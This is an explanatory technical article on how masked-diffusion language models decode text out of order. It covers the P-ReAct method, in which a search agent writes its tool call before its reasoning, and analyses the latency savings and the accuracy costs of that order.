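# Order-free decoding in diffusion language models and tool calls written before the reasoning

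## What are masked-diffusion models and tool-using agents?

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text (mostly words and parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary of a hundred thousand or more. Most language models write tokens one at a time, from left to right. A masked-diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. It need not fill them in the order they appear, and may fill the last before the first. This is called order-free decoding.

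The difference matters for agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools such as a search engine or a calendar. An agent normally writes its reasoning, then its request to the tool, and then waits for the result. A model that can generate text in any order could finish the request first and write the reasoning during the wait, which is called tool-first decoding. Whether that is a good idea depends on what each piece of text can influence, which differs between the two kinds of model.

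### Writing from left to right

An autoregressive model, the usual kind, treats the probability of a text of n tokens as a product. Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula doesn't restrict which distributions over texts are possible, because the chain rule of probability splits any of them this way. The restriction comes from the generation procedure. The model computes the distribution of the next token, picks one, appends it and repeats, so n tokens take n passes through the network. Each token can depend only on the tokens written before it, to its left, so a line of reasoning can affect only the text that comes after it.

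In Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the team turned off the separate thinking mode of Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, and asked it to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², giving the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 answered −1. It then worked through the steps correctly and got −25, but it had already written the wrong answer, so it had to append a correction.

### The ReAct loop

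Agents usually reason before they act for the same reason. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out what has become the standard loop: a thought, an action, then an observation, repeated until the task is done. Suppose a user asks which river runs through the town where Johannes Kepler was born. The model first writes a thought, to the effect that it needs Kepler's birthplace before it can look for a river. Then it writes a tool call:

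`{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "Johannes Kepler birthplace"}}`

The call is in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields that software can parse. The program around the model detects the call, runs the search and pastes the result (here, Weil der Stadt) into the text as the observation. The text now includes that result when the next turn starts, so the model can search for the river.

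Yao and colleagues formally describe a thought as an action that changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. It only adds to the context from which the model chooses its next step, so it can help an action only if the model writes it first. The researchers tested how much thoughts contribute by deleting them from the worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. Accuracy fell from 27.4 to 25.7 per cent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia passages, and from 60.9 to 58.9 per cent on Fever, a fact-checking set. These differences are modest, and the model is now very old.

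An agent in this loop has nothing to write while the search runs, because it has already written its reasoning for the turn and its next reasoning step depends on the result.

### Filling in blanks

Masked diffusion drops the left-to-right procedure. The model that made the approach well known is LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained as follows. They took a text from the training data, drew a number t at random between 0 and 1, and replaced each token, with probability t, by a special mask token. The network received the damaged text and had to predict the originals. Its loss on one such example is

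loss = −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | damaged text), summed over the masked positions i

and training lowers the average of this quantity over many texts, many values of t and many random maskings. Visible tokens contribute nothing. A small t leaves only a few masked tokens to score, and the factor 1/t makes up for that. The average loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the data, so pushing it down raises a floor under the probability that the model assigns to real text. The network also lacks the usual restriction on attention: every position can draw on every other, to its left and to its right.

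This loss equals the average loss of a model that writes one token at a time, taken over all possible orders. That equality is the formal basis for order-free decoding. A line of six tokens has 720 possible orders, including left to right. Training therefore prepares the network to continue from any pattern of filled and empty positions, though not necessarily equally well from each.

Generation reverses the masking. It starts with the prompt followed by a canvas, a fixed set of output positions that are all masked. Each pass through the network gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position at once. Filling every position with its top token after a single pass would give a poor result. Cai and Li (2026) explain in *Confidence-Based Decoding is Provably Efficient for Diffusion Language Models under Random Ordering* that the network predicts each position separately,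 and the product of these predictions ignores how the missing tokens depend on one another. Filling one position per pass removes this error but loses the speed gained by filling many at once. Practical decoders fill several positions per pass, and they need a rule for choosing which to fill first.

Masked-diffusion models usually decode with low-confidence remasking. In each round, the model predicts the most likely token at every masked position, and the probability it assigns to that token is its confidence. The decoder keeps the most confident predictions and remasks the rest. The schedule sets the fraction remasked to s/t in a step from time t down to time s.

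This example uses a canvas of six tokens and the question "How many legs do three spiders have?" The decoder runs for three rounds, with t falling from 1 to 2/3, 1/3 and then 0. The confidences in the table are invented, and a token without a number was fixed in an earlier round.

| Round | Pos. 1 | Pos. 2 | Pos. 3 | Pos. 4 | Pos. 5 | Pos. 6 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (0.81) | × (0.74) | 6 (0.48) | = (0.88) | 18 (0.41) | legs (0.93) | = and legs |
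| 2 | 3 (0.92) | × (0.95) | 8 (0.71) | = | 24 (0.64) | legs | 3 and × |
| 3 | 3 | × | 8 (0.97) | = | 24 (0.96) | legs | 8 and 24 |

In round 1, four of the six guesses (two thirds) become masks again, including the 6 and the 18, which would be right for insects. In round 2, with "=" and "legs" visible, the model predicts 8 and 24, still with moderate confidence. Two of the four new guesses (half) become masks again. In the last round none do, and the line reads "3 × 8 = 24 legs".

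If the model had assigned 18 a confidence of 0.95 in round 1, the decoder would have kept it, and every later prediction would have depended on it. The most likely completion would then have been "3 × 6 = 18 legs", which is consistent but wrong. A reader of the finished line could not tell that the answer came before the calculation. The last round has a different risk because it fills positions 3 and 5 in the same pass. Neither token depends on the other, so less decisive probabilities could have produced "3 × 8 = 18 legs".

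Under the standard remasking rule, only the current round's guesses can return to masks, so the model cannot take back tokens it kept in earlier rounds. LLaDA's algorithm assigns a confidence of 1 to every token that was already visible, so no such token can rank among the least confident. Committing a token here means making it permanently visible, and all later predictions depend on it. *MDPO* (2025) identifies this permanence as a limitation of LLaDA's rule and proposes a replacement that tracks the highest confidence each position has reached.

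Some samplers revise committed tokens. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) tested this on LLaDA with 32-token answers. The ordinary decoder first filled 28 positions. Over the next 32 steps, the paper's sampler masked the least confident visible tokens again (one per step on an arithmetic puzzle, four on a question-answering set) and refilled the same number. How much such revision helps is still disputed. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that the original evaluation of WINO, another such method, did not separate the benefit of revising tokens from the benefit of committing a variable number per round. When a paper says only that it used LLaDA's decoder, the standard rule is still the one to assume.

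### Why the length comes first

An autoregressive model stops when it writes an end-of-sequence token, so the user doesn't need to set the output length in advance. A masked-diffusion model can only predict tokens for positions that already exist, so the user must choose the number of masked positions before the first round, for example 512 with LLaDA. LLaDA fills any surplus positions with end-of-sequence tokens, and the software cuts the output at the first one.

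During instruction training, Nie and colleagues padded short answers with end tokens, and the model learned to predict them very readily. Low-confidence remasking, which commits the most confident guesses first, then commits far too many end tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, switching from a random choice of positions to low-confidence remasking had raised the base model's accuracy from 52.3 per cent to 64.7. On the instruction-tuned model, the same change lowered accuracy from 72.0 per cent to 12.9. Nie and colleagues fixed this by dividing the canvas into blocks of 32 tokens, filling the blocks from left to right, and using confidence to choose positions only within each block. Accuracy rose to 73.8 per cent.

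For LLaDA the blocks are just a decoding schedule laid over a network that still attends to the whole canvas. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, built them into the model itself. Their factorisation is the autoregressive one with blocks in place of tokens:

log p(x) = Σ log p(block b | all blocks before b)

Diffusion supplies each term of the sum. With blocks of one token, the training objective is equivalent, on average, to the autoregressive one, and with a single block as long as the text, the model is an ordinary diffusion model. A block diffusion model can keep adding blocks until it is done, so the total length no longer has to be set in advance, although the length of each block still does. It can also store the network's intermediate results for finished blocks (the key-value cache that makes autoregressive models efficient) and reuse them. A fully bidirectional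 model cannot simply do this, because each new token changes the computation at every position. But block diffusion is rigid, as *Set Diffusion* (2026) notes, because each block has to be complete before the next one starts.

An agent's decoder can choose whether to commit the tool call or the reasoning first only when a single block or canvas holds both. LLaDA-style models commonly use blocks of 32 tokens, which have room for a short search call and little else. If 200 tokens of reasoning come before the call in the text, the decoder will have committed nearly all of them before it starts the block containing the call.

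### Trained from scratch or converted

One way to obtain a diffusion language model is to train it from scratch. LLaDA, which has about 8 billion parameters, was trained this way on 2.3 trillion tokens. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, iLLaDA, which is about the same size and was trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. iLLaDA generates text by appending a block of masks, filling it by low-confidence remasking, and repeating until a stop token appears.

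Converting an autoregressive model into a diffusion model takes less training than training one from scratch. Dream, which has 7 billion parameters, started from Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, and needed only 0.6 trillion more tokens of diffusion training. The SDAR models are autoregressive models converted to block diffusion. DiffusionGemma was converted from the fully trained Gemma 4 26B A4B, using less than a tenth as many tokens as that model's original training.

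At this size, training from scratch is now competitive among base models, which have had no instruction training. iLLaDA averages 63.9 over eight benchmarks, compared with 61.4 for Dream and 63.3 for the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B. After instruction training, Qwen2.5 is well ahead at 77.1, compared with 67.1 for iLLaDA and 60.2 for Dream. The iLLaDA team attributes most of its model's remaining gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not. That is plausible, but nobody has yet run a matched comparison to test it.

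### The state of the technology in late 2026

Diffusion language models are now in commercial use, and speed is their main selling point. Google released DiffusionGemma with open weights on 10 June 2026, and O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, advertised text generation up to four times faster. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives a speed of about 1,500 tokens per second for a single user on one Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 204 for Gemma 4, or 303 when Gemma 4 uses a fast drafting technique. DiffusionGemma is faster because each pass yields about twenty tokens on average, although a pass takes roughly three times as long as one pass of Gemma 4. The advantage in total output disappears at around 32 simultaneous requests, when the processor no longer has idle capacity. Quality is also lower. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, DiffusionGemma scores 69.1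 and Gemma 4 scores 88.3. DiffusionGemma's own weights score 84.2 when run from left to right, so much of the loss on that test comes from parallel decoding rather than from the conversion to a diffusion model.

Mercury 2.5, a commercial model from Inception, followed on 8 September. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports a speed of 1,107 tokens per second, a 260,000-token context and support for parallel tool calls, and describes the model's quality as comparable to that of low-cost models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The LLaDA line reached 100 billion parameters with LLaDA2.0 in December 2025. Google's team timed a later version, LLaDA 2.1 Flash, at 375 tokens per second on eight Nvidia B200 processors. The speeds can't be ranked fairly because the hardware was so different.

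### Are DiffusionGemma's early choices final?

DiffusionGemma's canvas of 256 positions starts out full of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, according to both the technical report and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), so strictly speaking it is not a masked-diffusion model. *One Block Ahead* (2026) classes it as uniform-state diffusion, in which every position always holds a real token and can be revised until the block is complete.

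In each round, the network predicts all 256 positions again, including those already accepted. The sampler ranks the predictions by entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens. Starting with the lowest entropy, it accepts tokens until their entropies add up to about 0.1, then overwrites all other positions with new random tokens. A token accepted in one round can therefore be overwritten in the next, as *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) points out. The rounds end when the average entropy is very low and two successive predictions agree, which takes about 12 rounds on average and never more than 48. The canvas freezes only then, and the next one begins.

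The arithmetic problem that Gemma 4 got wrong shows the effect. DiffusionGemma, also told to put the answer first, began with the same wrong guess of −1. It changed the answer to −15 a round later and settled on −25 after five rounds, while also writing the reasoning below it. If a masked-diffusion model had committed −1 in its first round, the standard rule would have prevented it from changing that answer.

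The starting noise therefore determines whether a model can revise an early token. With the standard decoder, LLaDA, iLLaDA and Dream can't change a token once they have written it, while DiffusionGemma can change it until the canvas is finished. Inception did not say in its announcement which kind of noise Mercury 2.5 starts from. With any of these models, an agent that sends a tool call from a half-finished canvas loses the benefit of revision, because later rounds can't recall the request.

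## How can a diffusion model write the tool call before its reasoning?

*DLLM-Searcher* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a search agent of the same name that sends its tool call while most of the output block is still masked. Its decoding method is called P-ReAct (Parallel-Reasoning and Acting). The agent answers questions that need several facts from the web, and its only tool is Google Search. It runs on SDAR, an autoregressive model converted to block diffusion. SDAR originally used blocks of 64 tokens, but the team retrained it with blocks of 128, which can hold both a short piece of reasoning and a search call.

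Larger blocks alone are not enough. The team found that SDAR's writing order was hard to control and tended to revert to left-to-right within each block. P-ReAct imposes an order by making two additions to low-confidence remasking, and the published version is eleven lines of code.

### Reserving a place for the call

One turn of the agent goes like this:

1. Before the network predicts anything, the decoder writes an opening and a closing tool-call tag at two positions chosen in advance, towards the end of the block. Everything between them has to become the content of a call.
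2. In each later step the decoder adds 0.5 to the confidence of every position between the tags before it ranks the masked positions, and then commits the top one.
3. Once no masks remain between the tags, the program around the model reads the call and sends it to the search engine.
4. The network carries on with the positions that are still masked, which hold the reasoning. The reasoning stands above the call on the page. The next turn starts when the reasoning is complete and the search result has arrived.

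The team published a trace of one such turn, in which the agent had to find the stadium that shares a complex with the one that hosted the 1973 Pro Bowl, an American football game. By step 32 the model had finished a call with two queries, "1973 NFL Pro Bowl location" and a request for a list of stadiums in the complex, while every reasoning position was still blank. The model then filled in the reasoning roughly from left to right, which took nearly all the remaining steps, about three quarters of the total. In the reasoning, it set out what the agent needed to find and then wrote that it would first search for the location of the game, although that search had already been sent.

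### How strong is a bias of 0.5?

Suppose the most confident reasoning position has a confidence of 0.95 and the most confident call position has 0.50. The bias raises the call position to 1.00, so the model fills it first. If the call position started at 0.40, the bias would raise it only to 0.90, and the model would fill the reasoning position first.

The priority is strong because the decoder commits one token per step, so only one call position needs to have the highest score each time. A reasoning token can be committed before the call is complete only if its confidence is more than 0.5 above that of every remaining call position. Each committed call token also tends to make its neighbours easier to predict. The team reports that the call came first with a probability of nearly 100 per cent. A bias of 1 would have guaranteed this order, since no reasoning token can have a confidence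 above 1.

A single unfilled position can still delay the whole call, because the program can't send an incomplete query. For example, if no candidate for a name has a high probability, the decoder may fill in several more predictable words of the reasoning first.

The bias affects only how early the decoder commits a position and doesn't improve the prediction there. A call token with a confidence of 0.50 has an even chance of being wrong by the model's estimate, but P-ReAct will commit it before a nearly certain word of reasoning. Committing it that early can itself do harm.

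### Where does a good query come from, if the reasoning is still blank?

The team argues that the model has already done some of the reasoning internally. A masked position holds no text, but the network still computes an internal state for it, and the call positions can use that state. On this account, the model does some hidden reasoning at each decoding step and writes it out later. The evidence is indirect. The agent's accuracy barely changed when the call came first, whereas autoregressive Qwen3 models told to write the call first lost noticeably more accuracy.

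*Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (Jünger, Lovelace and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support from a different retrieval method. It uses Dream, lightly trained to write out its reasoning. At every step, the method adds the model's current best guess for every position, including those not yet committed, to the question and searches with the whole string. The retrieved passages replace the earlier ones in the prompt. One example question asks which city is home to the museum that displays the Mona Lisa. The question doesn't name the Louvre, but the name appears among the model's guesses before it commits an answer, so the next search can find where the Louvre is. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions each need several facts, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 44 per cent with a single search to 59 per cent with this method.

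A diffusion model's guesses about text it has not yet committed can contain useful information, but this doesn't prove that P-ReAct's calls use that information. Jünger and colleagues read the guesses and paste them into a query, with new evidence arriving at each step, while P-ReAct relies on the network to pass the information along internally.

Another explanation is that some tool calls need little reasoning. The two queries in the Pro Bowl trace, for example, mostly rearrange words from the question. If many of the agent's searches are like that, writing the call first would do little harm even without any hidden reasoning. The two explanations are compatible, and testing them would require calls whose arguments the model has to work out.

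### How much time can the overlap save?

Let R be the time the model needs to write the reasoning, C the time to write the call, and W the wait for the result. An ordinary ReAct turn does these one after another. P-ReAct writes the call first and then runs the other two side by side:

ReAct turn = R + C + W

P-ReAct turn = C + max(R, W)

P-ReAct saves min(R, W), the shorter of the reasoning time and the wait for the tool. If the reasoning takes 1.8 seconds, the call 0.6 and the search 0.9, ReAct needs 3.3 seconds. P-ReAct sends the call after 0.6 seconds, and the result arrives at 1.5 seconds, while the model is still writing its reasoning. The model finishes the reasoning at 2.4 seconds and can then start the next turn. This saves 0.9 seconds, or 27 per cent.

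The next table keeps the same reasoning and call and changes only the speed of the search.

| Search takes | ReAct turn | P-ReAct turn | Saved | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.6 s | 2.4 s | 0.2 s | 8% |
| 0.9 s | 3.3 s | 2.4 s | 0.9 s | 27% |
| 1.8 s | 4.2 s | 2.4 s | 1.8 s | 43% |
| 6.0 s | 8.4 s | 6.6 s | 1.8 s | 21% |

The share of time saved is largest when the reasoning and the wait for the tool are equally long, but it is always less than half because writing the call also takes time. The share is small when the tool is very fast, because there is little wait to overlap with the reasoning, and when the tool is very slow, because the model finishes reasoning long before the result arrives. The final turn of a task saves no time because the agent gives its answer without running a search.

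Agents that reason at length usually spend less time waiting for tools than reasoning, and the wait may be tiny by comparison. *ETA* (Mitra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) timed Qwen3-32B, an autoregressive model, on airline and retail customer service tasks with its thinking mode on. Although every tool call took at least two seconds, tool calls made up only 4.1 per cent of the running time. Fitting all of them into the reasoning time would make the agent only 1.043 times as fast. The case for tool-first decoding is therefore strongest when the reasoning is brief and the tool is slow, as with DLLM-Searcher and a live web search.

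Autoregressive agents can also run a tool while they reason, by guessing the call early. Mitra and colleagues started from a scheme called SPORK, in which the program copies the model's state as soon as the model begins to reason and forces the copy to write a tool call immediately. If the copy's confidence is high enough, the program runs that call while the original continues reasoning. When the original writes its own call, the program uses the early result only if the tool's name and all the arguments match exactly. Otherwise it discards the result and runs the original's call. On 155 of the customer-service tasks, SPORK took 3.1 per cent longer than plain ReAct, a difference well within the noise.

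The guess takes extra computation, but the agent's reasoning still determines which call counts. P-ReAct writes only one call, which later text cannot confirm or withdraw, so reasoning written during the wait can help only from the next turn onwards.

### Training a model that could not make a single call

SDAR could not do any of this before training. The team gave the untrained model 500 questions from HotpotQA under ordinary ReAct, and it failed all of them in the first turn because of formatting errors. In 156 cases it wrote only an end marker. In 142 it wrote some reasoning but no tool call, in 89 it garbled the tags around the reasoning, and in 35 it garbled the call itself. The other 78 failures were of rarer kinds. The team blames SDAR's earlier training, which included no examples of tool use or multi-step reasoning.

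The first stage of training taught SDAR to imitate Doubao-Seed-1.8, a much stronger model from ByteDance. The team drew 2,048 questions from the training set of each of three benchmarks and had Doubao-Seed-1.8 attempt each question once with the search tool. They kept the 3,977 transcripts that had a correct answer, complete reasoning and the right format, and trained SDAR on them by the usual masking method.

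The team masks the tool responses in both training stages and trains the model only on the text it has to write itself. The search results in a transcript come from the search engine, so if the loss counted them, the model would learn to make up results. Diffusion models have a further problem because attention inside a block runs in both directions. A result in the same block as its own call would reveal what the call had asked for, and the model would learn to write queries from information it won't have in actual use. Later turns still need the results as context, as they do when the agent is running.

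In the second stage, the imitation-trained agent tried each of about 8,000 further questions twice. The team kept the 2,237 questions on which both attempts were in the correct format but only one was right, and trained the model to raise the probability of the right attempt relative to the wrong one. A diffusion model's probability for a whole text has to be estimated from random maskings, and the estimates are noisy, so the team used variance-reduced preference optimisation to reduce the noise.

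### Accuracy and speed

The test used four sets of questions that take more than one fact to answer. The team took 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and all 125 from Bamboogle, the only set not used in the imitation training. In the table, "contained" is the percentage of responses that include the reference answer, and "judged" is the percentage that a language model marked correct. R1-Searcher, the strongest competitor in the comparison, is an autoregressive search agent trained by reinforcement learning.

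| Question set | After imitation, contained | Final agent, contained | Final agent, judged | R1-Searcher, contained | R1-Searcher, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 57.2 | 60.4 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.4 | 69.8 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 63.4 |
| Bamboogle | 64.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| MuSiQue | 24.4 | 29.0 | 29.8 | 28.2 | 31.4 |
| Average | 53.2 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

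The model completed no searches before imitation training and averaged 53.2 after it. Preference training added about four points. The final agent leads R1-Searcher by 3.9 points when the reference answer only has to appear in the response, but by only 0.1 when a judge has to accept it. The first measure favours long answers, so I would put more weight on the second and call the two agents level. The judge isn't entirely neutral either, because the model used, Doubao-Seed-1.8, also wrote the transcripts for the imitation stage. Two papers by other teams, *DiffuPlan* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) and *Metacognitive Decoding* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), have since reported much lower scores for DLLM-Searcher under other conditions.

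To measure the effect of the decoding order, the team ran the same trained agent under ReAct and P-ReAct. P-ReAct cut the average time per question by between 12.67 and 22.08 per cent, depending on the question set. The four reductions average 17.6 per cent, while the *DLLM-Searcher* project page gives a figure of about 15 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and fell slightly on the other two sets. This is a good result for an eleven-line change, if the decoding order produced it.

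### Was it the overlap?

P-ReAct and ReAct differed in their length limits as well as their order. Under P-ReAct, the agent had to fit each turn's reasoning and call into a single block of 128 tokens, while under ReAct it could continue reasoning into further blocks. The agent writes one token per pass, so each extra block can add as many as 128 passes through the network. Some of the time P-ReAct saved may therefore come from writing less.

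Such savings can be large. Mitra and colleagues later built an agent that stops reasoning early when several forced guesses in a row give the same call, that call's result has already arrived, and a separate check indicates that the model is about to use a tool. The agent wrote 24.4 per cent fewer tokens than plain ReAct and took 24.6 per cent less time, with no measurable loss in the quality of its actions. Almost all of the gain came from shorter reasoning rather than overlap. DLLM-Searcher is a very different agent with much less reasoning to cut, but the size of the effect shows that the block limit needs a control experiment.

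In the time model, overlap can save no more time than the agent spends waiting for searches. If overlap accounts for the whole reduction, searches must therefore have taken up at least 12.67 to 22.08 per cent of the running time under ReAct, which is quite possible with live Google searches. A cleaner experiment would limit ReAct to one block as well, or replay stored search results instantly under both methods. Overlap saves no time when searches are instant, so any remaining advantage for P-ReAct would have to come from the block limit.

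The accuracy comparison also favours P-ReAct, because the team used it to generate the attempts for preference training. The final model was therefore trained to write the call first, with no equivalent training for ReAct. The small differences in accuracy could hide a real loss from tool-first order that the training compensated for. Someone building an agent may not mind, since it is sensible to train a model for the order it will use. The bias matters more for the claim that a diffusion model can write its call first with almost no loss of accuracy. Testing the imitation-trained model under both methods would help to settle that claim.

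The settings also rule out parallel generation, the main attraction of diffusion models. With 128 steps for 128 tokens, the agent writes one token per pass, so none of its speed-up comes from writing tokens in parallel. A version that committed several tokens per pass would spend less time on its reasoning, leaving less time to overlap with the wait for the tool.

### A slot of fixed size

P-ReAct fixes where the call begins and ends before the model predicts any of it. A query longer than the slot won't fit, and a larger slot leaves less space for the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found a similar restriction in a diffusion agent that rewrites its own search plan. The agent scored 49.1 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer when each revision had a fixed space of 96 tokens, and 53.1 when a masked position could split into two as needed. Plans vary in length more than search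 queries do, so a fixed length probably hurts P-ReAct less.

A fixed end can usefully keep the model from writing past its tool call. Zhao, Lin and colleagues describe a case in which a diffusion agent without a fixed end went on to fill 40 positions after its finished call with a repeat of its earlier reasoning, all of which the program discarded.

Placing the tags also commits the model to making a call. The published code writes both tags at step 0 without checking whether the question needs another search, so something else has to make that decision. The model's confidence inside the tags is a poor guide. Mitra and colleagues forced their autoregressive agent to begin a tool call and recorded its confidence in the tool's name. Their threshold for sending a call let through 93.4 per cent of the turns in which the agent actually went on to use a tool, and 87.4 per cent of those in which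 it didn't. A separate check, in which the model could start either a call or a reply, distinguished the two kinds of turn much better. P-ReAct could use a similar check before it places the tags, which would take one extra pass.

### Why search is an easy case

DLLM-Searcher has one tool, which is read-only. A badly worded query wastes a little time and returns some irrelevant pages, and the agent can search again in the next turn. Jünger and colleagues rely on this tolerance for bad queries when they build queries from uncommitted guesses. They point out that a wrong token can corrupt an answer, whereas search engines work well even with noisy queries. Their method uses a guess in the query however low its confidence, but requires much higher confidence before committing the same guess to the text.

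A payment or an email to a customer can't be taken back if an agent sends it from a half-finished block and the reasoning then reveals a mistake. Speculative methods for autoregressive agents have the same problem with early calls. Mitra and colleagues handle it by saving the state of the environment beforehand and restoring it if the guess was wrong, which works in a simulated airline office but not for an email that has already been sent.

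Cao (2026), in *Continuous Interaction Diffusion*, objects to the tool-call interface itself. P-ReAct still needs a complete written call before a tool can run, and the result arrives as separate text that can't change the reasoning in progress. Agents that call and then wait can also choose a tool before their reasoning has settled. Cao proposes starting an external lookup as soon as the model's internal state shows that it needs information, and letting the result revise whatever the model is still working on. The proposal is a design without experiments so far, and it too covers only tools that read.

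## What is lost when the call comes first, and does an autoregressive agent lose more?

A model with exact probabilities would lose nothing by writing its tool call before the reasoning, because it would produce the same texts equally often in whatever order it filled the positions. Real models' probabilities are not exact, so the order can affect what they write, and a wrong call can do far more harm than a badly worded thought.

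### Why order would not matter to a perfect model

Suppose a user asks an agent for the population of Springfield, after a long conversation with clues to whether they mean the city in Massachusetts or the one in Illinois. Let C stand for the conversation, R for the reasoning and Z for the search query. To keep the example small, the reasoning can only favour one city or the other, and the model gives the four combinations these probabilities:

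| | Query: Massachusetts | Query: Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning favours Massachusetts | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Reasoning favours Illinois | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the model reasons first, it favours Massachusetts half the time and then searches for Massachusetts in nine of ten such cases, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it writes the query first, it searches for Massachusetts half the time and then writes matching reasoning in nine of ten cases, which also gives 0.45. The other cells work out the same way. In general,

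p(R | C) · p(Z | C, R) = p(Z | C) · p(R | C, Z)

because both sides equal the probability of the pair.

*Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (Jeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) points out that this result holds only if the model's separate predictions all come from one joint distribution and the decoder chooses a position before drawing a token from that position's probabilities. When low-confidence remasking samples at random, it instead draws a token at every masked position and keeps the draw with the highest probability, so an unusual token survives only if no other position has drawn a likelier one. DLLM-Searcher uses this rule with a bias added, so even perfect predictions would not guarantee it the same results in both orders.

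Imperfect predictions are the larger problem. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning*, built a diffusion agent for chemistry called ChemDiffAgent and analysed how order affects its errors. They measure loss by how little probability the model gave to the correct token, and split the expected loss of a decoding order into two parts:

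expected loss = H(text | C) + sum of the model's errors along the way

H is entropy, the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor, and it is the same for every order. Each error is the gap between the model's distribution at a position and the true one, given the tokens already visible. The errors depend on the order because it determines which tokens are visible at each prediction.

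Liu and colleagues conclude that the best order available to a diffusion model can't be worse than left to right, since the model can also decode left to right. That is correct, but it has little bearing on P-ReAct, which imposes an order to save time rather than searching for the one with the smallest errors.

### When mistakes differ in cost

A wrong word in the reasoning may do no harm, while a wrong word in the call can send the agent to the wrong city. Liu and colleagues represent this by giving the two kinds of error different weights, w_Z for the call and w_R for the reasoning. For a model with exact probabilities, the weighted losses are

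call first: w_Z · H(Z | C) + w_R · H(R | C, Z)

reasoning first: w_R · H(R | C) + w_Z · H(Z | C, R)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

w_Z · [H(Z | C) − H(Z | C, R)] − w_R · [H(R | C) − H(R | C, Z)]

Each bracket is the amount by which knowing one of the two reduces the uncertainty about the other. This amount is the same in both directions. It is called the mutual information and written I(Z; R | C), so the difference is

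(w_Z − w_R) · I(Z; R | C)

Reasoning first has the lower loss whenever call errors cost more and the reasoning tells the model something about the call.

In the Springfield example, the two queries are equally likely beforehand, which is one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Reasoning that identifies the right query 90 per cent of the time leaves 0.47 bits, so it supplies 0.53. Suppose a bit of uncertainty costs 5 in the call and 1 in the reasoning:

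| Order | Cost in the call | Cost in the reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call first | 5 × 1.00 = 5.00 | 1 × 0.47 = 0.47 | 5.47 |
| Reasoning first | 5 × 0.47 = 2.35 | 1 × 1.00 = 1.00 | 3.35 |

The difference is about 2.1 (4 × 0.53). It would be zero with equal weights, and 26 if the call were a payment with a weight of 50.

Liu and colleagues derived the formula to argue for diffusion in cases where a risky decision comes before safer, informative content in the text, so an autoregressive model has to write the risky part first. In one turn that they published, ChemDiffAgent wrote the tags and the argument structure early and left parts of the molecule's text notation until late. In an ordinary ReAct turn, however, the reasoning comes before the call, so an autoregressive agent already writes in the lower-loss order. P-ReAct uses the freedom of a diffusion model to write the call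 first, which is the higher-loss order.

### Does a lower loss mean fewer wrong calls?

With exact probabilities, the agent would send just as many wrong queries if it reasoned first, because each of the four combinations in the first table comes up equally often whichever order the agent uses. The formula shows an advantage for reasoning first because it scores the call with the correct reasoning already written. A working agent has to write that reasoning itself from the same conversation, so the reasoning adds no new facts.

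Reasoning before the call also helps real agents because a network does a limited amount of computation for each prediction. The clues about Springfield were in the conversation from the start, and a perfect predictor would have used them at once. A real network may still be at fifty-fifty when it has to write the query. Writing out the reasoning lets it work through the clues and build on each intermediate result. The 0.53 bits in the example are then best read as work that the reasoning does for an imperfect network, and how much is lost without that work depends on the network's weights.

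The loss from writing the call first therefore has to be measured. It should be small when the query follows almost directly from the question, and large when the agent has to work out the call's arguments.

### What can a diffusion model use while the reasoning is blank?

When an autoregressive model writes its call first, it computes each call token from the prompt and the part of the call already written, and it has no positions for the reasoning yet. A diffusion model with a block of 128 tokens has perhaps 90 blank reasoning positions next to the call, and the call positions can use the internal states of those blank positions. The diffusion model therefore does more computation before it commits a call token.

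The extra computation runs in parallel, though. A pass has the same number of layers however many positions it covers, so more blank positions don't allow a longer chain of steps in which each depends on the last. The results are also discarded when the pass ends, unlike written reasoning, which stays in the context. The next pass receives only the committed tokens and the remaining masks. Until P-ReAct has finished the call, the only new committed tokens are those of the call, so hidden reasoning can carry over from one pass to the next only through the words of the query.

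Repeated prediction may also help a diffusion model, because its guess at a masked position in the call can improve as the rest of the call fills in. The second of two queries can then fit the first. The opening words of a query benefit less. In the turn that DLLM-Searcher shows, the model wrote the call roughly from left to right, leaving a few tokens for later. A search call opens with fixed fields, such as the tool's name, that contain no information about the question, so the earlier passes had probably added little that could help the model choose the query's first words.

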